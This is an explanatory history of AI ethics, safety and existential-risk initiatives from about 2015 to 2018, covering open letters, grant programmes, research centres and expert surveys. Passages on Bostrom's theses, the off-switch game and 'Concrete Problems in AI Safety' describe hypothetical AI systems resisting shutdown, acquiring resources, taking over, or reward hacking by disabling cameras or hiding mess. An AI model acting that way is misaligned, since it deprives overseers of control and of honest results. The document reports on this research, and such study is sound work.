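# AI ethics, legal and existential-risk initiatives of the mid-2010s

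## What came before 2015, and who the initiatives were

Between about 2015 and 2018, universities, charities, parliaments, engineering societies and technology companies produced the first large wave of guidance on how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it dealt with systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants or defendants, and some with machines that did not yet exist but that a number of scientists thought could one day end human civilisation. These bodies wrote open letters, ran grant competitions, founded research centres, took evidence in parliamentary committees, drafted technical standards and published lists of principles. A few asked lawmakers for new laws.

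### The older institutes

Before 2015, only a few small groups worked on such questions full time, and they focused mainly on the most extreme risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It originally aimed to speed up the development of advanced AI, but Yudkowsky came to fear that such systems would be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. It was initially set up for three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*, and closed in April 2024.

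In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype, proposed a similar group at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It would study technologies that might wipe out humanity, from biotechnology to AI. The Centre's announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, took its title from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever made. He argued that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing ever better machines.

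An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovers therefore counts even if many people survive it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the Cambridge centre's executive director, gave nearly the same definition in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interview *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* and used an asteroid impact as the example.

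### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had already examined these worries once as a profession. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's oldest scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's charge, which AAAI still publishes, was to judge what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect of machines at or above human level, and to respond to fears that people could lose control of them. It also covered economic, legal and ethical effects, and what researchers might do in advance, including policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

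The panel had twenty-five members, nearly all computer scientists. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, wrote that Horvitz had intended a reflection largely internal to the field. One group, under David McAllester, studied the pace of progress and the question of control. A second, under Milind Tambe, was first titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances" but reported on shorter-term challenges. A third, under David Waltz, covered ethics and law. The groups talked by email and phone for several months, and on 21 and 22 February 2009 nineteen members met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

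In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, admitted that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They also liked the symbolism, since molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, to decide how to handle recombinant DNA safely. The chairs thought the two meetings had only a sense of responsibility in common. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, while AI researchers openly found their own progress a little disappointing.

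Panel members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The control group suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Yet members wanted more research on how to verify the range of behaviour of a complex system, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood properly.

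The nearer-term findings resemble an early version of the following decade's agenda. The second group asked for work on privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and smooth handovers between automated and human control. It also warned of malware that could learn about its victims over long periods. The third group discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen harm, and what it means for a machine to display feelings it does not have. It recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, few of whom sat on the panel.

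The panel itself produced little. The chairs' report of August 2009 was an interim one of a few pages, and AAAI's page on the panel has that kind of chairs' report and some briefing slides but no final report. The panel's main legacy was indirect, through AI100, a study that is to report every five years for a century. Horvitz (2014) argued in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel's questions were too large for a single sitting, and he persuaded Stanford University to host the study.

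### What had changed by 2015

Selman's *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated slide talk, reported that five years after the panel a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think progress was speeding up dramatically, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. The technique behind this was deep learning, in which a network of many layers turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into steadily more abstract descriptions. Training compares the network's answer with the right one and adjusts the numbers inside each layer to reduce the error. The core ideas dated from the 1980s but needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had. In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in object recognition. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) then reported an error of 4.94 per cent on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of image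 in which a program fails if the right label is not among its first five guesses. The winner of the 2014 contest had scored 6.66 per cent, and the published human figure was 5.1 per cent. Object recognition was a narrow skill, however, and Selman still listed common sense as an unknown. In his example, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a program has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a British start-up, for a sum that press reports put at between $400 million and $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* cited a report that the deal included an ethics board for AI.

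Public alarm rose in the same months. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an opinion piece, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, complaining that almost nobody outside four non-profit institutes did serious research on the risks. The four were the three older groups and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded that year. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in the summer. Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* reported that in October Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and called for international regulation. In December the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*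 quoted Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the maker of a chatbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

Of all this, only Bostrom's book made a full argument. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, set out its steps. Software can copy itself, and its makers can edit it and give it more memory, so machine intelligence has room to grow well past the human level. Bostrom modelled the speed of that growth as a ratio:

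rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard each further gain is to get. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, the rate of improvement could rise steeply, and one project might pull far ahead of all the others. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and to acquire resources. If both are right, a powerful system with a carelessly chosen goal would, by default, be a threat to people.

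Critics mainly disputed how suddenly a takeover could happen. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills with no single place to improve it, so no one project could outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably makes it advance faster, which is roughly what the ratio depends on. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, suspected that the growing complexity that limits human minds might limit machines too. These are serious objections to a sudden takeover. They are weaker against the two theses about goals, which would also hold for a system that arrived slowly, though a slow arrival would leave more time to notice and correct mistakes. Brundage thought the takeover question was unsettled but agreed with the book that research should start early,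 even if such systems were decades away.

Selman saw no consensus among researchers on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments and ban some of them, whereas Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the face recognition or navigation software the drones use. Selman preferred built-in safeguards, such as provable limits on what a system can do, or a separate program that monitors it.

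### Terms

Selman's safeguards belong to AI safety, which is research on making AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what their designers and users intend. AI ethics studies what AI systems and their makers ought to do, and offers guidance on it. In this period it mostly concerned systems already in use, each built for a particular job. Grosz and Stone, who helped lead AI100's first study, wrote in 2018 that general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, was still science fiction.

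The other terms describe the form that guidance takes. Binding law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that courts or states can enforce. Soft law consists of written norms that no court enforces directly, such as principles, codes and voluntary standards. A principle is a short general statement of what AI or its makers should respect, such as privacy or transparency. A technical standard is more exact. A standards body adopts it by a formal procedure, and it sets requirements or a process that someone can use to check a product or an organisation.

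Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans. A principle would state that the bank should be transparent about its decisions. A technical standard would list what an explanation must contain and how an auditor tests for it. A statute could give a rejected applicant a right to that explanation, enforceable in court. A standard that begins as soft law gains legal force once a statute or contract requires it.

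### The main initiatives of 2015 to 2018

Inventories of the period's initiatives differ a good deal. *AI initiatives underway to inform broad cross-sector standards*, a table in an article on digital health research, lists ten programmes. Ca' Foscari University of Venice lists fourteen general reports from 2017 to 2019, eleven of them European. Only the ethics initiative of the engineers' society IEEE and the European Commission's expert group appear in both.

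For each kind of instrument, the selection below includes the one or two examples that were first of their kind or that later work relied on most. The year given is the year of launch or, for reports and resolutions, of publication. The selection leaves out national AI strategies, ethics codes of single companies, reports by learned academies, individual research papers and institutes founded before 2015. It also favours work in English from North America, Britain and the European institutions. Chinese bodies, for example, were active in these years but do not appear.

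| Year | Initiative | Host | Funder | Instrument | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Letter on robust and beneficial AI, with grants | Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk; Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | Open letter; grant competition | A research agenda and grants for AI safety |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Independent non-profit, San Francisco | Musk, Sam Altman and other private backers | Research laboratory | Published research; a charter (2018) |
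| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University of Cambridge, with partner universities | Leverhulme Trust | Research centre | Academic research on AI's effects |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Research centre | Technical research on AI safety |
| 2016 | AI100, first study | Stanford University | Eric and Mary Horvitz | Expert panel | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* |
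| 2016 | White House review of AI | Office of Science and Technology Policy | US government | Official inquiry | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2016 | Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems | IEEE | IEEE | Guidance and technical standards | *Ethically Aligned Design* (first edition 2019) |
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Independent non-profit | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Company consortium, later with civil-society members | Shared best practices |
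| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | The institute's donors | List of principles | 23 principles |
| 2017 | Resolution on civil law rules on robotics | European Parliament | Public funds | Proposal for law | A request to the European Commission for legislation |
| 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab | Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others | Grant fund | Research on AI in public life |
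| 2017 | AI Now Institute | New York University | Foundations and technology companies | Research centre | Annual reports on AI in use |
| 2017 | Expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons | United Nations, Geneva | Member states | Treaty talks | Non-binding guiding principles (2019) |
| 2018 | Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | UK House of Lords | Public funds | Parliamentary inquiry | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* |
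| 2018 | High-Level Expert Group on AI | European Commission | Public funds | Expert panel | *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) |

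## The 2015 open letter, its research agenda and the first grants for AI safety

### The conference and the letter

The Future of Life Institute, less than a year old and staffed almost entirely by volunteers, held its first conference, *The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges*, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's founders included the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the whole meeting. The organisers admitted no journalists and applied Chatham House rules, which according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015) meant that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission.

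Seventy-nine people took part. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, several Google employees, a number of economists, and existential-risk researchers such as Nick Bostrom. Howie Lempel, who advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on global catastrophic risks, also attended and later worked closely on the grants.

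The open letter was out by 11 January, with more than 70 signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, the existential-risk centre at Cambridge that had helped to organise the meeting. It had 8,600 signatories by the end of the year, and the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now lists 11,251. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning; all three founders of DeepMind; both chairs of the AAAI panel of 2008–09; and Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

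The signatories recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that such systems "must do what we want them to do". The letter contains no mention of extinction and no demands on governments or companies, so people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, signed it. According to an Oregon State University news release, he considered basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks more realistic risks than machines that try to destroy humanity. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers thought safety research respectable, but weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

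Days later, on 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, who had attended the conference, was giving $10 million for a worldwide grants programme under the Future of Life Institute. Most of the money was for technical research.

### The research agenda

The letter came with a list of research questions, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which divides them into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities begin with economic questions about the order in which machines will take over different jobs and how this will affect the wages of less skilled workers. Another short-term question is about legal liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than gratitude, so the paper considers what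 legal framework would still let the public benefit from the safer cars.

The rest of the short-term part is computer science, under four headings that return in the long-term part.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, stated in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Programmers had already verified a complete operating-system kernel. A robot is harder to verify because its designers know its surroundings only in part and it may keep learning after they have finished. The long-term problem is verifying a system that rewrites itself. Such a system should check that a new version reasons soundly before switching to it. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant strength cannot prove its own consistency, and the obvious way to prove an equally strong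 successor sound fails for the same reason.

The problem of validity is that a system can meet its formal requirements and still do harm. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible can do very well by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody knows how to write down all the relevant preferences for a system that acts across many areas of life, so the long-term question is whether machines could learn them, perhaps by watching what people do.

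Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Russell and his co-authors asked how AI could help detect intrusions. As a long-term question, they asked whether engineers could build a "container" for an AI system that might itself be the attacker.

Control concerns what people can do once a flawed system is running. A near-term question is how a self-driving car should hand control to its driver. The long-term question, which follows from the instrumental convergence thesis, is whether a capable system can be designed to have no reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers call such a system corrigible.

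Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of machines surpassing people at most mental tasks was enough to justify work on the long-term questions in 2015, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. One or two famous blunders do not show how often sceptical forecasts fail, and the insurance argument supports only modest spending, though that was all they wanted. They also quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and objected to some people calling their agenda "anti-AI". The agenda's four headings were still useful in 2020, when *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* placed many of its own research directions within these priorities.

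### The competition

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out the rules for the first $6 million of Musk's money. Projects had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far outgrew its abilities at the time. It offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy.

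Applicants first sent a short summary, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited the more promising applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a review panel met in late June to decide the awards. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winners from almost 300 proposals.

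That is a success rate of about one in eight. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total requested at $105 million, and the awards in its table add up to $6.70 million, or about 6 per cent of the money requested. (The same report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, and the institute's current page on the programme gives $6.5 million.) The median award was $125,000. The mean was higher, at about $181,000, partly because of a single grant of $1.5 million for a policy centre.

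Musk's money alone would not have paid for all this. The institute could spend up to $6 million on the first round, but had to spread it over three years at $2 million a year. Most applicants wanted the same sum in each year of their project, so any project shorter than three years left money unused in the remaining years. For example, if the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.7 million a year and one-year projects costing $0.3 million, it would have used the whole first-year budget but left $0.3 million unused in each of the next two years, spending $5.4 million instead of $6 million.

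Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, covered the shortfall with $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that with $6 million, the panel would have had to reject some promising proposals. The extra money let it fund all those it judged strongest, including shorter ones. Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year time frame. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed, although the panel might have funded some of them anyway by reducing other awards.

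The grant also gave Open Philanthropy a say in the selection. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, read first-round applications with Lempel and joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants.

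### What the second funder criticised

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the overall result, but it published an unusually frank list of complaints. The most serious concerned project budgets. The institute had emailed finalists, urging them to cut their budgets and predicting a much higher success rate for projects of $250,000 than of $500,000, and a higher one still for those of $100,000. This was defensible because the institute capped university overheads at 15 per cent, so a dollar from it paid for more research than a dollar from a US federal agency. Still, ten of the 32 project awards were below the advertised minimum of about $100,000, and none exceeded $343,000. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's staff noted with surprise that many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost.

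Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason, and that the withdrawals partly explained why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 winning projects mentions deep networks in its title, a Georgia Institute of Technology project on predicting when such a network will be wrong. The shortage of deep learning projects was a weakness, since deep learning was behind most of the progress that had made AI safety urgent.

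Other complaints were about organisation. Applicants were unsure which research was eligible and whether they should negotiate the overhead limit with their universities. The institute was also raising money from Open Philanthropy while advising it on the quality of the applications. Lempel's team found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than it had expected from the institute's estimate.

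The funder also disclosed social ties to organisers and applicants. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the research agenda and helped to run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision. Beckstead was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and people from both bodies applied. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Stuart Russell, another co-writer of the agenda, won the largest project grant, and Dewey's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, shared the $1.5 million for a policy centre. In such a small field this hardly proves favouritism, and GiveWell thought that the panel had judged on quality without unduly favouring insiders. But the reviews were confidential,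 so outsiders cannot check GiveWell's assessment.

### Four of the projects

Russell's $342,727 grant funded research at Berkeley on how machines could learn what people want. In the existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions, assumes that they are optimal, and infers which goals would explain them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, identified two flaws in this method. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted that person's goal would try to get coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible also teaches the robot poorly, because it never learns, for example, where the spare beans are.

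Their remedy was to treat the situation as a game for two players who receive the same reward. The person knows a number θ that describes the goal. The robot does not, and has to work it out from what the person does. In their example the two make office supplies, and

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.51, so that the person very slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot at first considers every value of θ equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average and turns out 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1.00, the robot can infer near-indifference and make 50 of each, worth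 50. By giving up 0.02 the person gains 4.1. Expert behaviour is thus not always the best demonstration, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. They also proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current situation and the robot's current beliefs about θ, which makes it far easier to compute than in most games with hidden information, though still hard.

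The same group then applied this approach to the off-switch problem from the agenda. A robot that is certain of its objective will disable its switch, but one that is unsure will let a person switch it off, because the person probably knows of something bad about the plan. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reported both results, along with Russell's remark that people need not know what they want, because a request is only evidence of their real wishes. In the formal game, however, the person knows θ exactly. The robot's willingness to be switched off also depends on its doubt, so a robot that grew confident in a mistaken goal would no longer allow it. In the summer of 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell more than $5.5 million, sixteen times the original grant, for a new centre at Berkeley.

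Dietterich received $200,000 to study what he called unknown unknowns. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will assign any object to one of those kinds, even if it belongs to none of them. In first-year tests, the team found that with more training data, one standard type of classifier became more confident that unfamiliar objects were familiar ones. A deep network trained on ordinary photographs showed a similar effect on pictures from a computer game.

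The team's method gives each object an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold is difficult because nobody has labelled examples of unforeseen objects. But engineers can collect a large unlabelled sample from the real world and estimate what share of it is new. Suppose a sample of 10,000 objects contains 1,000 new ones, and familiar objects set off the alarm 2 per cent of the time. Then 180 alarms come from the 9,000 familiar objects. If there are 1,170 alarms in all, the other 990 come from new objects, so the system detects 99 per cent of them. Kumar's (2016) *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* described this work, which the team presented in 2018, as the first method with a theoretical guarantee for detecting such objects. The guarantee holds only if the estimated share of new objects is not too low, and it does not limit false alarms. Dietterich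 was still working on the problem years later and reported his progress at a major AI conference in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024).

The $1.5 million grant founded the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom. The centre proposed to formulate, analyse and test ways of regulating a technology before anyone had built it. Its researchers wrote on whether AI developers should share their work openly and on how to interrupt a learning system safely. An AI governance programme grew out of the centre and in March 2018 published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national strategy. The centre was slower to produce policies. Jade Leung, one of the researchers, admitted to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, that the team had no sufficiently robust and concrete recommendations for the near term.

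One of the smallest grants, $50,000, went to Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, who later helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback. He proposed a system that does what its operator would have done if consulted. This was meant to be faster than constant human control and safer than letting a machine pursue a fixed goal alone. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might not understand the problem well enough to give useful guidance.

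The programme's overall effect is harder to judge. By April 2017 the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops, but these counts are weak evidence of quality. Open Philanthropy considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine more worth funding in their own right. It thought that eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway, and it would probably not have chosen the six policy and strategy projects itself. It had also become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as safety work. An official of the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, in part because of the open letter, and the foundation then used some language similar to the institute's in a call for proposals. This may have done more than any single grant to advance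 the letter's only request, which was for more research.

### The institute's later letters

Each of the institute's later open letters asked for more than the last. In July 2015 it helped organise one calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk, Russell and Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one, but the letter made far more people aware of the risks of AI than the Puerto Rico letter had.

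In 2025 the institute went further, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. By December 2026 no government had adopted the prohibition. Only the first of these appeals got what it asked for, which was research that one donor could start funding within the week.

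## University centres and institutes for existential risk

Each of the 2015 grants paid for a single project and ran out within about three years. A research centre keeps people working on a subject for longer. A philanthropist or foundation gives a university money for research posts, and the university provides a name, offices and a payroll. The centre's staff publish papers, advise governments and train younger researchers, who take their knowledge of the subject to their next jobs. Governments don't have to follow the advice, and the papers may go unnoticed outside the university for years.

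### How a centre works

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford is the best-documented example. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter by the journalist Tom Ough, traces it to James Martin, a writer on computing who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's institute. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalled in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it began with only three salaried researchers besides the director. They sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement.

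The Future of Humanity Institute received larger donations after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Eight of its researchers spoke to the UK Parliament at various times, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. From 2018 the institute ran a two-year programme for young researchers and paid for doctoral scholarships. Most posts lasted two or three years because Oxford could hardly dismiss anyone, and the institute renewed only about 30 per cent of first contracts.

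Belonging to a university also created administrative work. One administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was the actual effort it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

### Five centres compared

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no host university, so it avoided such trouble, but it also had no students and less academic standing. The other four centres belonged to universities and differed mainly in how much of the subject they tried to cover.

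| Centre | Founding question | Main funding | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (2000) | How can people keep control of machines more capable than themselves? | Private donors | Mathematics and logic |
| FHI, Oxford (2005) | What are humanity's long-term prospects, and how might technology change them? | James Martin, later Open Philanthropy | Philosophy, probability, forecasting |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge (2012) | Which technologies could end civilisation, and how can people prevent it? | Jaan Tallinn, foundations | Workshops and policy studies across several risks |
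| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge (2016) | How will AI affect people, soon and in the long run? | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million | Humanities, social science and computer science |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2016) | How can engineers design AI that reliably benefits people? | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Proofs and experiments in computer science |

The centres were closely linked. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, was FHI's administrator before becoming the first executive director of the Cambridge existential-risk centre, and FHI was a partner in the Leverhulme centre.

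The centres also depended on a few donors. By 2016 FHI had received roughly £4.2 million from Martin's school at Oxford, the insurer Amlin and private individuals. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, more than three times the earlier total. Such dependence could let one funder's opinions decide what a whole field studies, and the field could shrink if that funder lost interest. Sandberg thought the foundation's money gave researchers more freedom. In its early years the institute had shaped its research to win academic grants, whereas unrestricted money from a foundation that shared its aims let researchers choose their own topics. His argument is good on day-to-day freedom but weaker on the range of opinion, since a foundation that worries about existential risk is unlikely to fund a centre whose staff think the risk is exaggerated.

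### A technical agenda: the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made a speculative danger researchable by breaking it into machine-learning problems that engineers could already work on. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and none listed any of the five centres as an affiliation. They contrasted their approach with that of FHI and MIRI, which in their view had not focused much on modern machine learning. But they drew on the centres' ideas, including the cooperative learning game from Stuart Russell's group, and one author, Paul Christiano, had a 2015 grant.

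"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Two of the problems arise because the designer has written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess in the office, it may disable its cameras or cover the mess up, which is reward hacking.

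In other cases the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a lost phone, but it can only occasionally ask the staff whether they are missing anything. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from such limited feedback.

Things can also go wrong while the robot is learning, even with the right objective. It has to try new ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). And habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

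The discussion of side effects shows how hard even the vase is. Nobody can list every object that the robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment:

penalty = distance between the present state and the starting state

A robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes people make. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, because it may drop the box if it suddenly stops.

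Another idea is to penalise the robot's potential influence, measured by a quantity from information theory called empowerment. Empowerment is roughly the amount of information that the robot's choice of actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove its option of smashing it later.

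They paired the problems with experiments that researchers could run at once. One was to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, test it on noisy or accented speech, and check whether it could detect when it was likely to be wrong. The main advantage over more philosophical work was that experiments could show when a proposed solution failed. It was uncertain whether solutions found on small systems would still work on far more capable ones. The authors expected the same basic problems to grow in importance as AI improved, but a penalty that works on a robot too simple to find a way round it is only weak evidence that it would work on a machine capable of doing so.

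### A survey: when will machines outperform people?

FHI asked experts how soon very capable machines might arrive, which partly determines how urgent such work is. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a first attempt, a short questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The sample was poor. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Walsh suspected that other researchers would be more cautious.

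For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 (21 per cent) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on it would not be especially likely to answer.

The central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent after 9 years and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. The average for those with first degrees from Asia reached 50 per cent after 30 years,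 compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America.

The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be extremely good. The survey also included part of an argument by Russell about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

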